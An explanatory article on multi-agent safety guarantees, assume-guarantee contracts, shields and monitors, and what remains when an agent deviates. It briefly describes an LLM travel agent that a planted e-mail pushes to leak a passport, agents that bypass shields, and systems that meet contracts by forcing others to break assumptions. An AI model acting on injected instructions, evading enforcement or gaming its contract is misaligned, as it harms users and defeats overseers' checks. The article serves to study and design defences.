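# Safety guarantees in multi-agent systems when an agent breaks its contract, and how far monitors can restore them

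## What does a safety guarantee for several agents promise, and on what condition?

A multi-agent system is a group of decision-makers that act in a shared environment, such as aircraft in the same airspace, robots in one warehouse, or software agents that buy and sell for different owners. A safety guarantee for such a system is a mathematical proof that a specified bad event never happens in any run. Engineers usually start by writing down, for each agent, what it must guarantee to the others and what it may assume about them, which together are called a contract. They then prove that the agents cannot together cause the bad event if they all keep their contracts. The guarantee covers only runs in which its assumptions hold, and these normally include the assumption that every agent keeps its contract.

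### Agents, traces and properties

An agent is anything that repeatedly observes its situation and picks an action. The running example in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 article in *Communications of the ACM*, is a delivery drone that chooses a compass direction at each step, while the wind may push it into a neighbouring cell of the map. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, by Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), the agent is a large language model with tools it can call, for instance to issue a refund.

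Each run of a system produces a trace. The drone's trace is the list of map cells it passes through, and the refund agent's is the ordered list of its tool calls. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run as an infinite sequence of states s₀s₁s₂… (if the program stops, its last state repeats forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. A system has the property if every sequence it can produce belongs to the set, so a single run outside the set is enough to show that the system lacks the property.

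A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Any trace that violates it has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair. Alpern and Schneider's first example is mutual exclusion, the rule that two processes never execute their critical sections at the same time. If they do, an observer can identify the step where the violation occurred.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Unlike a safety property, it can't be violated by any finite stretch of a run, because every such stretch has some continuation that satisfies it. "Every request for service eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, since the answer could still come however long a customer has waited. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. For example, "the drone eventually reaches its target" is a liveness property, but requiring it to arrive within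 30 minutes makes it a safety property, because the requirement is violated once 30 minutes pass without the drone arriving.

An agent can often satisfy a safety property by doing nothing. For example, a drone that never takes off will not collide with anything. It therefore matters how much useful behaviour a safety guarantee rules out, and this concern is the main reason for having contracts.

### Contracts, compliance and violation

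The idea of a contract predates its use for agents. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) traces it to a logic for sequential programs, in which the programmer states what must hold before a command runs and what will hold afterwards. Programs that run at the same time can interfere with each other, so computer scientists added conditions on what other programs may do while a command runs. Industry had a separate reason to want contracts. A carmaker combines parts from many suppliers, each of which designs its part on unwritten assumptions about the rest. Benveniste and colleagues cite market figures from 2008 in which 63 percent of integration, test and verification tasks in the car industry ran late. A contract puts the assumptions in writing and makes someone responsible for each duty.

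A contract is a pair (A, G). The assumption A describes the other agents and the environment, and the guarantee G is what the agent must do while A holds. In Xiao and colleagues' refund example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid information about authorisation, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. An agent meets its contract if every trace it can produce is either in G or outside A. So if the policy service supplies a wrong limit and the agent then refunds too much, the agent has not broken its contract, even though money is lost.

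An agent complies with its contract when the contract permits every action it takes. An agent that breaks its own guarantee commits a violation and is called a deviating agent, whether the cause is a software bug, a misread instruction or a deliberate attack. The definition does depend on which part of the contract failed, so Xiao and colleagues record a failed assumption and a broken guarantee as different verdicts.

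The separation gets harder when agents make assumptions about one another. Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026), in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, point out that two agents that assume each other's guarantees can both break their own, each on the grounds that the other did so first. On a literal reading of (A, G), neither is at fault, so a sound proof has to exclude such circular reasoning.

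### Two agents and one forbidden combination

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a minimal example. Its agents learn by trial and reward, which is called reinforcement learning, and share one team reward. At some state, agents 1 and 2 each choose 0 or 1. The joint choice is unsafe only if both choose 1, written (1,1). Suppose the team earns most from (1,0), where agent 1 chooses 1 and agent 2 chooses 0.

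A central controller that sees both choices before they take effect could allow the three safe pairs and block the fourth, (1,1). Without one, each agent has its own list of permitted actions, called a mask, and any combination of entries from the two lists can occur. Two lists that allow both (1,0) and (0,1) must each contain a 1, so they also allow (1,1). No pair of separate lists allows exactly the three safe pairs, so the designer must either block a safe pair or allow the unsafe one.

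The cautious approach allows each agent only the actions that are safe whatever the other does. Action 1 is safe for agent 1 only if agent 2 chooses 0, so agent 1 may not take it, and the same reasoning rules out action 1 for agent 2. Both agents must then always choose 0, and the team loses its best outcome. If agent 2 promises always to choose 0, agent 1 can rely on that promise and may choose either 0 or 1, which makes (1,0) available again.

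| Joint choice | Safe? | Possible if both are cautious? | Possible if agent 2 keeps its promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | yes | yes | yes |
| (1,0) | yes | no | yes |
| (0,1) | yes | no | no |
| (1,1) | no | no | no |

The promise has a price, since (0,1) stays out of reach. A team that preferred (0,1) would need the mirror-image arrangement, with agent 1 promising 0 and agent 2 free to choose. In terms of contracts, "always 0" is agent 2's guarantee and agent 1's assumption. (Adalat and colleagues use the word "contract" for the whole bundle of promises, one per agent; each agent then assumes all the promises except its own.)

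The same reasoning applies in larger cases. In Pressure Plate, one of the six environments in which Adalat and colleagues tested their method, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. The safety requirement is that until the team reaches the goal, a runner inside or beyond a doorway always has a way back. A cautious runner must allow for a holder walking off at any moment, so it has to stay out of the doorways. If the holders promise not to leave their plates before the team reaches the goal, the runner may go through. In three of the six environments, including Pressure Plate, no set of cautious masks could meet the chosen requirement.

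Kanno and colleagues describe the same drawback in control engineering, for networks of physically coupled subsystems. A subsystem that treats its neighbours' behaviour as unknown must allow for everything they might do, and the margin this requires grows as the designer divides the network more finely.

### Watching and intervening

A monitor checks whether a running system has broken a property. For agent 2's promise, a monitor needs only two states, "kept so far" and "broken". It moves to "broken" the first time agent 2 chooses 1 and stays there.

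Some duties cannot be judged so promptly. Xiao and colleagues consider a guarantee of the form "whenever a trigger occurs, a response eventually follows". If no response has followed a trigger, their monitor leaves the case open, because the response may still arrive. The missing response counts as a failure only when the session ends.

Enforcement goes further than judgement because the mechanism blocks, changes or replaces actions to keep the system from breaking the property. A shield is a mechanism that enforces the property at every step. It can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, like the masks above, or let the agent choose first and then replace an unsafe action with a safe one.

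Either way, the shield has to look ahead. The drone's map in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* has a cell that contains no building, but from which a gust could push the drone into one whichever of the two available moves it makes. A shield must therefore keep the drone out of that cell. The safe region is the set of states from which permitted actions can keep the system safe forever. If the drone ends up outside the region anyway, the only option left is a fallback, a simple predefined behaviour such as braking or landing.

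### Three kinds of assumption

Behind a proof about several agents stand assumptions of three kinds, and it pays to keep them apart because they fail for different reasons.

The most visible condition is compliance. Adalat and colleagues' guarantee applies to runs in which every agent picks an action from its mask at every step. In the example, agent 1 can safely choose 1 only because agent 2 keeps choosing 0.

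The model of the environment must also be right. A proof is about a mathematical description of the system, and it cannot show that the description fits the world. If (1,0) is also dangerous in the real machine and the designer missed it, both agents can keep every promise and still cause harm, even though the proof is formally correct.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) breaks this assumption into parts for software agents that make payments and bookings. The model must include every state that an operation can pass through, including failures and half-finished operations. The system's records must also stay true of the world. A record that a payment was within budget proves little if the service charged an extra fee. Wording a record as "the hotel reported a confirmed booking at noon" keeps it true after a later cancellation, which would make "the booking is confirmed"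 false. Because a system can fully obey an incomplete contract, the written clauses must also capture the protection that people wanted.

The remaining kind of condition concerns information and access. Each agent must be able to work out its own mask from what it can observe and from knowing which set of promises is in force. In the two-agent example, suppose agent 1 believes that agent 2 has promised 0, and agent 2 believes that agent 1 has. Each is then free, as far as it knows, to choose 1, and the pair (1,1) can result although neither agent has broken any promise it knows of. Adalat and colleagues allow promises to change only between training episodes, when all agents start afresh.

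Monitors and shields depend on similar conditions. A monitor can evaluate only what it can observe, so it cannot check the result of a tool call until the tool returns. A shield is of little use if the agent can bypass it. In an example from Ciliberto and colleagues, an agent with its own access to a mailbox could delete or send messages while an approved tool is reading the same mailbox. Security engineers use the term "complete mediation" for the condition that every action that matters passes through the enforcement mechanism.

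### Safe if all comply, safe even if some do not

Two quite different claims go by the name of a safety guarantee. Let E stand for the assumptions about model, information and access. "Safe if all comply" means that

E and (agents 1 to n all comply) ⇒ the bad event never happens.

"Safe even if some do not" is stronger. It means that for every set D of agents that the designer has agreed to tolerate as deviating,

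E and (all agents outside D comply) ⇒ the bad event never happens, whatever the agents in D do.

The stronger claim is incomplete until the sets D of deviating agents it covers are specified. These might be any single agent, any third of the agents, or one particular untrusted agent. In the running example, the cautious masks give the stronger guarantee when either agent deviates alone, because the other agent's 0 is enough to avoid (1,1). The arrangement with the promise loses that protection against agent 2, which could choose 1 when agent 1 also chooses 1.

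Demanding the stronger claim everywhere can leave an agent with too few permitted actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that a drone may be unable to rule out a collision with other aircraft that fly highly irregularly. The shield therefore permits an action if the drone can afterwards keep the probability of a collision, over a fixed number of steps, below a chosen threshold. This is a weaker promise than "never", and it needs a model of how likely the irregular flying is.

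Ciliberto and colleagues instead enforce the contract. Their agent must attach a machine-checkable proof to every tool call, and a gatekeeping program runs the call only if the proof shows that the call respects the contract. In their worked example, a travel agency's agent tries to book a partner hotel that lacks the required rating, and later, prompted by a planted e-mail, tries to send a customer's passport to a stranger. The gatekeeper blocks both calls without having to recognise the motive. The guarantee holds even for hostile agents, because it depends on seven assumptions instead of on trust in the agent. These include that the proof checker is sound, that the model covers what the tools can do and that the agent has no other way to act. Ciliberto and colleagues consider only one agent under one contract, so it remains open how far the approach works when several agents depend on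 one another.

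## Why can agents rely on one another's promises when all of them comply?

In the two-agent example, agent 1 may choose 1 because agent 2 has promised 0, and agent 2's promise doesn't depend on agent 1. Many teams have more complicated dependencies. Computer scientists handle these with assume-guarantee reasoning, in which they prove something about each agent separately, under assumptions about the others, and then combine the proofs into one about the whole team. The usual notation is ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩, which means that component C guarantees G if A holds. The hard part is combining the proofs without making any promise ultimately depend on itself.

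### A chain of promises

That problem can't arise if the agents stand in a line and each relies only on those before it. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) illustrates this with a platoon of cars under adaptive cruise control. The cars are numbered from back to front, so car 1 is last. Every car except the front one has a controller, which chooses once a second whether to brake, hold speed or accelerate. The front car belongs to the environment and behaves partly at random. Each controller receives its car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between the two. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres.

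Giving each car a shield that keeps the gap in front of it within those limits works only for car 1. If car 1 runs into car 2, both stop, and car 2 can no longer keep its distance from car 3. Car 2 cannot rule out a crash from behind, even if it can observe the gap behind it, so no shield can guarantee its front gap.

Brorholt and colleagues solve this by letting car 2 assume that car 1, which is behind it, never crashes into it. Car 1's own shield ensures this. Car 3 then assumes the same of car 2, and so on up the line. Car 1's promise doesn't depend on any other car's, and each later promise depends only on ones already proved. Most human drivers reason in the same way, watching the car ahead while trusting the driver behind not to hit them.

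The general theorem, in which agents 1 to n promise φ₁ to φₙ, has a short proof. To build the shield for agent i, the designer removes from the model every action that could break the promises of agents 1 to i−1, then looks for a shield that guarantees φᵢ in this trimmed model. The earlier agents' real shields permit no more than the trimmed model does, so every run of the real system is also a run of the trimmed model under agent i's shield. Since φᵢ holds on all runs of the shielded trimmed model, it also holds in the real system. The theorem requires that the shields together always leave some joint action open.

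Separate shields also take far less time to compute. For a platoon of three cars, Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute one central shield and gave up after 12 hours, with less than 3 percent of the work done. When they cut the maximum gap from 200 to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate ones took 3 seconds. A single car's shield for the full 200 metres took 6.5 seconds, and copies of it were enough for a platoon of ten because all the controlled cars face the same situation.

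The guarantee reduced performance. The learning task rewarded short gaps between cars, and the best controllers trained without shields kept shorter gaps than the shielded ones, with a total cost of 16,854 against 26,435. Brorholt and colleagues found that the unshielded cars drove so close together that they risked crashing.

In their other case study, ten chemical production units pass material to one another and finally to two consumers. The safety requirement is that no tank overflows and that the two units that feed the consumers never run dry. One of those two cannot avoid running dry on its own, because its outside supplier delivers too little when demand peaks. The designers therefore made every unit promise never to run dry, although the safety requirement includes this only for the two that feed the consumers. They chose these promises by hand and describe finding good ones as an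 art.

### When two agents rely on each other

Many teams have no such order. If two agents each need the other's promise, neither proof can come first. *A Logical View of Composition* (Abadi and Plotkin, 1993) considers a tempting rule for this case, which is unsound as stated because its reasoning can be circular. Under the rule, if p₁ keeps M₁ provided that M₂ holds, and p₂ keeps M₂ provided that M₁ holds, then the two together keep both.

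Abadi and Lamport (1995) show both outcomes with a two-process system in *Conjoining Specifications*. Process C controls a number c, and process D controls a number d. Each process keeps copying the other's number into its own, and both numbers start at 0.

Suppose process C promises that c is always 0 provided that d is always 0, and process D promises the reverse. Both numbers do stay at 0 for ever, so mutual reliance leads to the right conclusion. Now suppose C promises that c will eventually be 1 provided that d eventually is, and D promises the reverse. Each process still keeps its promise if both numbers stay at 0 for ever, so mutual reliance doesn't guarantee that either becomes 1.

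The two cases differ in whether some process has to break its promise first. If "always 0" fails, there is a first moment at which a number changes. The process that changed it violated its contract, because the other process had kept its promise up to then. Failures to reach 1 are, in Abadi and Lamport's words, "sins of omission that do not occur at any particular instant". No process fails first, so the same argument does not apply. This is the difference between safety and liveness properties from the previous section, and it explains why circular proofs normally allow only safety properties as assumptions.

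### The guarantee must outlast the assumption by one step

To turn the "who broke it first?" argument into a proof, Abadi and Lamport strengthen the contract. An agent with assumption E and guarantee M must satisfy the following condition for every n ≥ 0:

if E holds for the first n states, then M holds for the first n + 1 states.

Suppose each of two agents assumes the other's guarantee. Neither agent has broken its guarantee before the run begins, so by the condition with n = 0, both guarantees hold in the first state. If both guarantees have held for the first n states, so have both assumptions, and the condition extends the guarantees to state n + 1. By induction, both guarantees hold for every finite stretch of the run. If they are safety properties, they therefore hold for the whole run, because a safety property can only be violated in some finite stretch. This last step fails for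 "eventually 1", because an endless run of zeros violates it even though any finite stretch of zeros could be followed by a 1.

The extra step matters because two agents can break their promises at the same instant. Suppose a contract required only that M last as long as E. Two agents could then both switch from 0 to 1 at step 8, and each would be within its contract, since its assumption failed at step 8 too. With the extra step, both are in breach: each assumption held through step 7, so each guarantee had to hold through step 8. This also removes the mutual excuse that Kanno and colleagues worried about. Only an earlier breach counts as an excuse, and two breaches cannot each be earlier than the other. (If the model lets only one agent change anything at a time, simultaneous breaches are impossible and the weaker contract is just as good.)

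The stricter condition would restrict only an agent that could foresee a breach by the others and break its own promise first. An agent that decides based on what has happened so far cannot do this, and Abadi and Lamport point out that the plain form "E implies M" and the stricter form allow the same implementations.

They credit *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (Misra and Chandy, 1981) with the first theorem they know of that handles such circles. Its processes communicate only by messages, so it is natural to count messages instead of time steps. A follow-up, *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples* (Misra, Chandy and Smith, 1982), proves safety by induction on the number of messages sent, and handles liveness separately with techniques like those for proving that a program terminates.

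Abadi and Lamport's Composition Theorem covers any number of agents and an outside environment. To apply it, one must prove that the assumption about the environment and all the agents' guarantees together imply each agent's assumption. They must also imply the whole system's guarantee, which has to hold for at least one step longer than the assumption about the environment. Guarantees may include liveness properties, but only their safety parts can be used to justify other agents' assumptions. As of 1995, Abadi and Lamport had applied the theorem only to toy examples.

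A sound rule never proves anything false, but it may be incomplete, meaning that it cannot prove some true statements. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* shows that several rules that are sound for both safety and liveness cannot prove certain simple true statements, most of them about liveness. It also gives a circular rule that is both sound and complete.

### From promises to lists of permitted actions

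All of this assumes that the agents' behaviour is fixed. Agents that learn by trial and reward change their behaviour, so the designer has to construct limits within which the promises hold whatever the agents learn. Adalat and colleagues do this for circular promises.

Each agent has one local obligation, which is a formula in a temporal logic restricted to safety properties. The formula is built with operators such as "always" and "in the next step", and it may mention only facts in that agent's own vocabulary.

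A program then translates each obligation into an automaton, a small machine that reads the run one state at a time and stores what matters for the obligation. The automaton enters one of its bad states exactly when no continuation of the run could satisfy the obligation, and from then on it can't leave the bad states. The two-state monitor for "agent 2 always chooses 0" is one such automaton.

The next step is to build a combined model whose states have the form (s, q₁, …, qₙ), where s is the state of the environment and qᵢ is the state of agent i's automaton. In each combined state, the designer needs a mask for every agent. Adalat and colleagues call the set of all combinations that take one entry from each agent's mask a rectangle. A rectangle is acceptable if every combination in it leads to an acceptable state under every environment response that the model allows.

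That definition is itself circular, since it explains acceptable rectangles by acceptable states. The computation deals with this by starting with too many states and deleting:

1. Keep all combined states at first.
2. Delete each state in which some automaton is bad, and each state that has no non-empty rectangle leading only to states still on the list.
3. Repeat until a round deletes nothing.

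The procedure stops because the number of states is finite. The remaining states form the greatest fixed point, which is the largest set that the deletion step leaves unchanged, and they are the safe region for this contract.

Suppose that in the two-agent game, agent 2 promises "always 0" and agent 1 promises nothing. The first round deletes every state in which agent 2's promise is broken. In the next round, each remaining state has a rectangle of actions, {0, 1} for agent 1 and {0} for agent 2, that keeps the game within the remaining states. The program therefore deletes no more states, and the two sides of the rectangle become the agents' masks. If several rectangles would work, the program picks the one with the most permitted actions in total.

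A contract is certified if the obligations together imply the overall safety requirement and the starting state lies in the safe region. The program checks all the obligations at once, so the agents do not have to be put in order. After this check, each agent needs only its own mask and does not have to communicate with the others while it acts.

### The proof, and the line that uses compliance

Adalat and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that if a contract has its certificate and every joint action comes from the masks, the run never leaves the safe region and satisfies the overall safety requirement. In the proof below, xₜ is the combined state at time t and aₜ is the joint action taken in that state.

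1. The starting state x₀ is in the safe region, because the certificate requires it.
2. Suppose that xₜ is in the safe region. The masks at xₜ then form a rectangle, and every joint action in that rectangle leads only to states in the safe region.
3. **Every agent takes an action from its mask, so aₜ is in the rectangle. (This line uses compliance.)**
4. Therefore xₜ₊₁ is in the safe region, however the environment responds within the model. By induction, so is every later state.
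5. No state in the safe region contains a bad automaton state, so every agent's obligation holds throughout the run.
6. The obligations together imply the overall safety requirement, so the run satisfies it.

The induction follows the same pattern as Abadi and Lamport's. If the promises have held up to now, the masks ensure that they also hold at the next step.

The proof depends on the agents' behaviour only in line 3, which applies to every agent at every step. If any agent takes an action outside its mask, the joint action falls outside the rectangle, and from then on the theorem gives no guarantee about the next state. Staying within the mask can also be stricter than keeping one's obligation. Where several rectangles were acceptable, the program chose one, so an action found only in the rejected rectangles is forbidden even if it would not by itself break the agent's promise.

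The remaining conditions concern the certificate, the model and the information the agents have:

- The contract must have passed both tests, and the run must begin in a starting state that the certificate covers.
- The finite model must contain every successor state that the real environment can produce. It must also assign the right truth values to all the facts that the obligations mention. Probabilities play no part, because an unlikely transition counts as much as a likely one.
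- Each agent must be able to work out its own mask. The theorem itself is about joint actions and doesn't mention this, but agents without communication cannot follow their masks otherwise.
- If training switches between contracts, all agents must use the same one for a whole episode.

### Two door-holders and a runner

The theorem is useful in Pressure Plate, the door-and-plate task from the previous section. Each of the two doors is open exactly while its assigned holder stands on the matching plate, and the runner must always have a way back until the team reaches the goal.

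Adalat and colleagues built a comparison team with ordinary shields, but they had to forbid its runner from ever entering a doorway, so it never gets across. In their certified contract, the holders must guarantee that they stay on the plates, and the runner must guarantee the safety requirement itself. The runner's mask can then allow it to step into the doorway, but the theorem does not cover a run in which a holder leaves its plate.

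The holders can keep their promises by standing still, whatever the runner does. Only the runner relies on the others' promises, so an ordered argument like the one for the platoon could probably have handled this task too. RWARE, a simulated warehouse, is a harder case. An empty robot there may block a robot carrying a requested shelf. In some situations the two must make compatible moves in the same step, and no move by the blocking robot is safe against everything the carrier might do.

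What counts as safe can depend heavily on how a requirement is worded. In the door task, the program that checks whether the runner has a way back treats walls and closed doors as obstacles but ignores the other agents, so a runner would still count as safe if a teammate were blocking its way back.

### What the experiments tested

Adalat and colleagues tested the method in six simulated environments with 15 algorithmic variants, including learners with no shields, ordinary shields or contract shields. The standard set-ups had two or three learning agents each.

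| Environment | Safety requirement | Contracts searched | Contracts certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | every follower keeps a safe gap | 12,001 | 22 |
| Connector | reserved routes stay clear | 4,097 | 81 |
| Flatland | no train gets stuck in a deadlock | 4,097 | 337 |
| Level-Based Foraging | no attempt to load food fails | 4,097 | 390 |
| Pressure Plate | the runner always has a way back | 2 | 1 |
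| RWARE | empty robots make way for loaded ones | 1,369 | 16 |

The maximums of 12,001 contracts searched and 390 certified come from different environments. In five of the six environments, the number searched is one more than a limit set in advance, so it probably reflects that limit more than the number of possible contracts. The certified contracts also vary less than their number suggests, since no environment had more than two retained contracts that imposed anything stricter than the safety requirement.

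During training, a selection rule tests the certified contracts and favours those that earn the team more reward. Because every candidate is certified, the rule can pick a low-reward contract but not an unsafe one. If the collection includes a contract whose masks permit the best safe joint behaviour, shielding need not reduce the team's reward. Whether it includes one depends on how expressive the language of obligations is and how extensive the search was.

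In the three environments where ordinary shields could meet the safety requirement, teams with contract shields earned more reward than teams with ordinary shields, and almost as much as a shielded team under central control. In the other three, contract shields let the team do the task with a safety guarantee, which ordinary shields could not.

None of the experiments placed a deviating agent in a shielded team. The masks kept every agent compliant in the shielded runs, and agents in the unshielded runs had no masks to break. The reward curves therefore show how much useful behaviour the guarantee allows, but not how a team performs when one member ignores its mask and the others still rely on it.

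### Promises with numbers attached

The promises so far are either kept or broken. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) attaches a time limit and a required probability of success to each subtask. In its maze, a chess knight, rook and king press plates to open gates for one another until the king reaches a throne. The team succeeded in every final evaluation on three benchmarks, with five training runs on each. Here too, the method assumes that the other agents behave well. An agent with no part in the current subtask must follow an idle policy that does not interfere. In the maze, an idle agent stays where it is and so keeps pressing any plate it stands on.

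Dewes and Dimitrova (2024), in *Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements*, score how well a team meets its specification on a scale from 0 to 1. In their example, two vehicles deliver goods to a construction site and a third provides a video feed. The shared duty to answer calls from the site counts for half of the total, and each vehicle's own requirements count for a sixth. A delivery vehicle loses half of its own score if it travels in bad weather, and all of it if it goes too long without returning to base. If the calls and bad weather never stop, the best possible total is 5/6. The team can reach it if both delivery vehicles lose half of their own score, or if one loses its whole score and the other loses nothing. The contract specifies which of these divisions the team may use and what each vehicle may then expect of the others.

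Dewes and Dimitrova prove that a team that satisfies such a contract always achieves the best total its environment permits, and that every team that always achieves this total satisfies some contract of this kind. They checked contracts for six systems with three to six agents. For the delivery vehicles, the check took 329 seconds, while checking the whole system at once had not finished after 30 minutes. After a change to one vehicle, rechecking took 24 seconds. For some of the smaller systems, checking the whole system at once was faster.

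Their contracts also state what an agent must do when the others fall short. If the others keep to the assumption but make it impossible for the agent to do its part in an agreed division, it only has to meet its own requirements as well as possible. If they break the assumption, the agent has no obligations.

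## What is left of the guarantee after one agent breaks its contract?

Dewes and Dimitrova's rule, that an agent has no obligations once the others break its assumption, holds for assume-guarantee contracts in general. A contract (A, G) means "if A, then G", which is vacuously true when A is false. An agent whose assumption has failed therefore meets its contract whatever it does next, and a proof that relied on the contract no longer gives any information about that agent.

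### What the contract still requires

Kanno and colleagues make the exemption visible by writing every contract in saturated form. They replace the guarantee G with a larger set Ĝ, which contains everything in G and also every behaviour in which the assumption fails:

Ĝ = G ∪ (everything outside A).

Exactly the same agents meet the contract as before.

In the two-agent game, the exemption leaves agent 1 with no duties. Its assumption is that agent 2 chooses 0, and its guarantee is that the unsafe pair (1,1) doesn't occur. The guarantee therefore allows (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). Saturation also allows every pair in which agent 2 chooses 1, which adds (1,1), so Ĝ contains all four pairs and agent 1 is free to choose 1. Agent 2's contract has no assumption and allows only (0,0) and (1,0). As long as both contracts hold, only those two safe pairs can occur. If agent 2 breaks its contract, only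 agent 1's contract remains, and it allows (1,1).

Abadi and Lamport's stricter contract, in which the guarantee must outlast the assumption by one step, only postpones the exemption by that step.

One breach can also release several agents in turn. Kanno and colleagues draw an arrow from group D to group C if D is able to break what C assumes about it. They prove that the local contracts together ensure the specification of the whole network exactly when each group's guarantee is strong enough for the neighbours that rely on it and the arrows form no loop. Their argument also shows that a breach by D can release only the groups that can be reached by following arrows from D. A group that breaks its guarantee without breaking its contract must have an incoming arrow from another group that broke its guarantee. If there are no loops, tracing these arrows back eventually leads to a group that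 broke its contract. In the platoon of cars from the previous section, the arrows run from back to front, so a breach by the last car can release every controlled car ahead of it, while a breach by the foremost controlled car releases none.

### The two-agent game after a deviation

The table shows which pairs can occur when an agent steps outside its mask.

| Who deviates | Both agents cautious | Agent 2 has promised 0 |
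|---|---|---|
| nobody | (0,0) | (0,0) or (1,0) |
| agent 1 alone | (1,0), safe | cannot happen: agent 1 may choose either action |
| agent 2 alone | (0,1), safe | (0,1), safe, or **(1,1), unsafe** |
| both | **(1,1), unsafe** | cannot happen |

The contract gives agents more freedom of action but makes the system less tolerant of mistakes. Suppose that an agent that should choose 0 chooses 1 by mistake once in a thousand steps, and that the two agents' mistakes are independent. Cautious agents then produce (1,1) about once in a million steps, because both must slip at the same moment. If agent 1 relies on the promise and chooses 1 every time, one slip by agent 2 is enough, and (1,1) occurs about once in a thousand steps. If both agents run the same faulty software, their mistakes are not independent and the once-in-a-million estimate is too low. The next section covers how many deviating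 agents a larger design can tolerate.

The proof also stops applying permanently after a harmless violation. Suppose agent 2 chooses 1 once, at a step where agent 1 happens to choose 0. Nothing bad has happened, but the automaton that tracks agent 2's promise enters a bad state and stays there. Every later state is therefore outside the safe region, and Adalat and colleagues define the masks only inside that region. Agent 1 then has no list of permitted actions, even though it could keep the game safe forever by always choosing 0.

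### How the failure reaches an agent that complied

In Pressure Plate, the runner relies on two holders to keep the doors open. Suppose the runner has passed the first door and is on its way to the second when the first holder steps off its plate. Under the rules of the simulation, the following happens in a single step:

1. All three agents choose their moves. The runner takes one from its mask, which still counts on both doors being open.
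2. The simulation carries out the moves one after another in a random order. The holder leaves its plate.
3. When all the moves are done, the simulation checks the plates. It finds the first one empty and closes the first door.
4. The runner is now beyond a closed door with no way back, and the team hasn't reached the goal. This violates the safety requirement.

The runner had no chance to react. If the holder steps back onto the plate at once and the door reopens, the run still counts as unsafe.

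The runner never left its mask, so it complied, but clearing it of blame is surprisingly hard. In the certified contract, the runner's own obligation is the safety requirement itself, so its automaton has entered a bad state along with the holder's, and someone who looked only at the automata would find two agents at fault. The runner would also be in breach under Abadi and Lamport's stricter contract, because its guarantee failed in the same step as its assumption and not a step later. Only comparing each agent's actions with its mask singles out the holder. Dewes and Dimitrova rule out this kind of contract by requiring that other agents can never break an agent's guarantee by a bad choice of their own. The runner's obligation would fail that test.

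The harm depends on when the holder leaves. If it leaves before the runner has entered the doorway, the door closes in front of the runner and the safety requirement still holds. Once the runner is through, its cautious mask is useless, because that mask only keeps it out of the doorways. Agent 1 in the two-agent game is better off, because retreating to "always 0" works at any time. An agent that acts on a promise may be unable to withdraw when the promise is broken.

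The runner could still sensibly continue through the second door to the goal. But the contract gives it no reason to do so, and the shield is undefined in this state, so it provides no guidance.

### Four aims

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) discusses this shortcoming in reactive synthesis, where a program constructs a controller automatically from a specification. The specification usually has the form "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold", and the assumptions describe the controller's environment, which includes any other agents. A specification of this form allows any behavior once an assumption fails. A human engineer would probably still write something reasonable for that case, but a synthesis program may use the freedom for something else, such as making the circuit smaller.

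They propose four aims for a good system:

- Be correct: keep the guarantees if the environment keeps the assumptions.
- Don't be lazy: keep the guarantees as well as possible in as many situations as possible, even when an assumption has failed.
- Never give up: if you can't keep the guarantees against every behaviour of the environment, still try to keep them when you can.
- Cooperate: where possible, allow or help the environment to keep the assumptions.

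Their flight-control example shows how the two middle aims differ. A system must serve arriving planes on time, assuming that fewer than 100 arrive at once. When too many arrive, a controller that is merely correct may stop serving planes altogether. One that isn't lazy would turn the extra planes away or respond a little more slowly. The system may also be able to handle far more than 100 planes if they don't all signal an emergency at the same time. It can't guarantee service to that many, because they might all do so, but a controller that never gives up would serve them as if they won't.

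Bloem and colleagues compare approaches by how they rank the four possible outcomes of a run. Only the order within each column matters.

| Outcome | Plain "if A, then G" | Error-resilient | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| assumption and guarantee both hold | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| assumption fails, guarantee holds | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| assumption holds, guarantee fails | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| both fail | 1 | 1 | 0 |

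Under the plain implication, a run where both the assumption and the guarantee fail is no worse than one where both hold. The cooperative ranking puts runs where both fail last, even below the one case the plain implication forbids, where the assumption holds but the guarantee fails. This ranking suits a multi-agent system, where one agent's assumption usually fails because another agent has broken its guarantee.

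### Keeping a contract by making others break theirs

In the cases so far, another agent made the assumption fail. But an agent that owes nothing once its assumption fails has a motive to make it fail. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises the team's owners a win, provided that no player gets injured. The coach can avoid breaking the promise by working hard to win, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

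In one formal example, an environment makes requests and a system grants them. The assumption is that the environment makes infinitely many requests but never repeats a request before receiving a grant. The guarantee is that the system grants each request in the next step. If the system never grants anything, the environment must violate the assumption, because after its first request it can only repeat the request without a grant or make no more requests. The implication "if the assumption holds, every request gets a grant" is therefore true in every run, and a synthesis program may return this useless system as a correct solution.

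A stricter reading of the implication excludes this trick. It requires that the system not break a safety guarantee before the environment has broken a safety assumption, and it is standard for GR(1), a restricted temporal logic that allows fast synthesis. The system that never grants anything fails this requirement because it misses its deadline one step after the first request, when the environment has broken no assumption. But if the guarantee requires only that each request eventually gets a grant, the trick works again, because the system never reaches a moment at which it has broken the guarantee. Liveness guarantees like this one cause the same problem for circular proofs.

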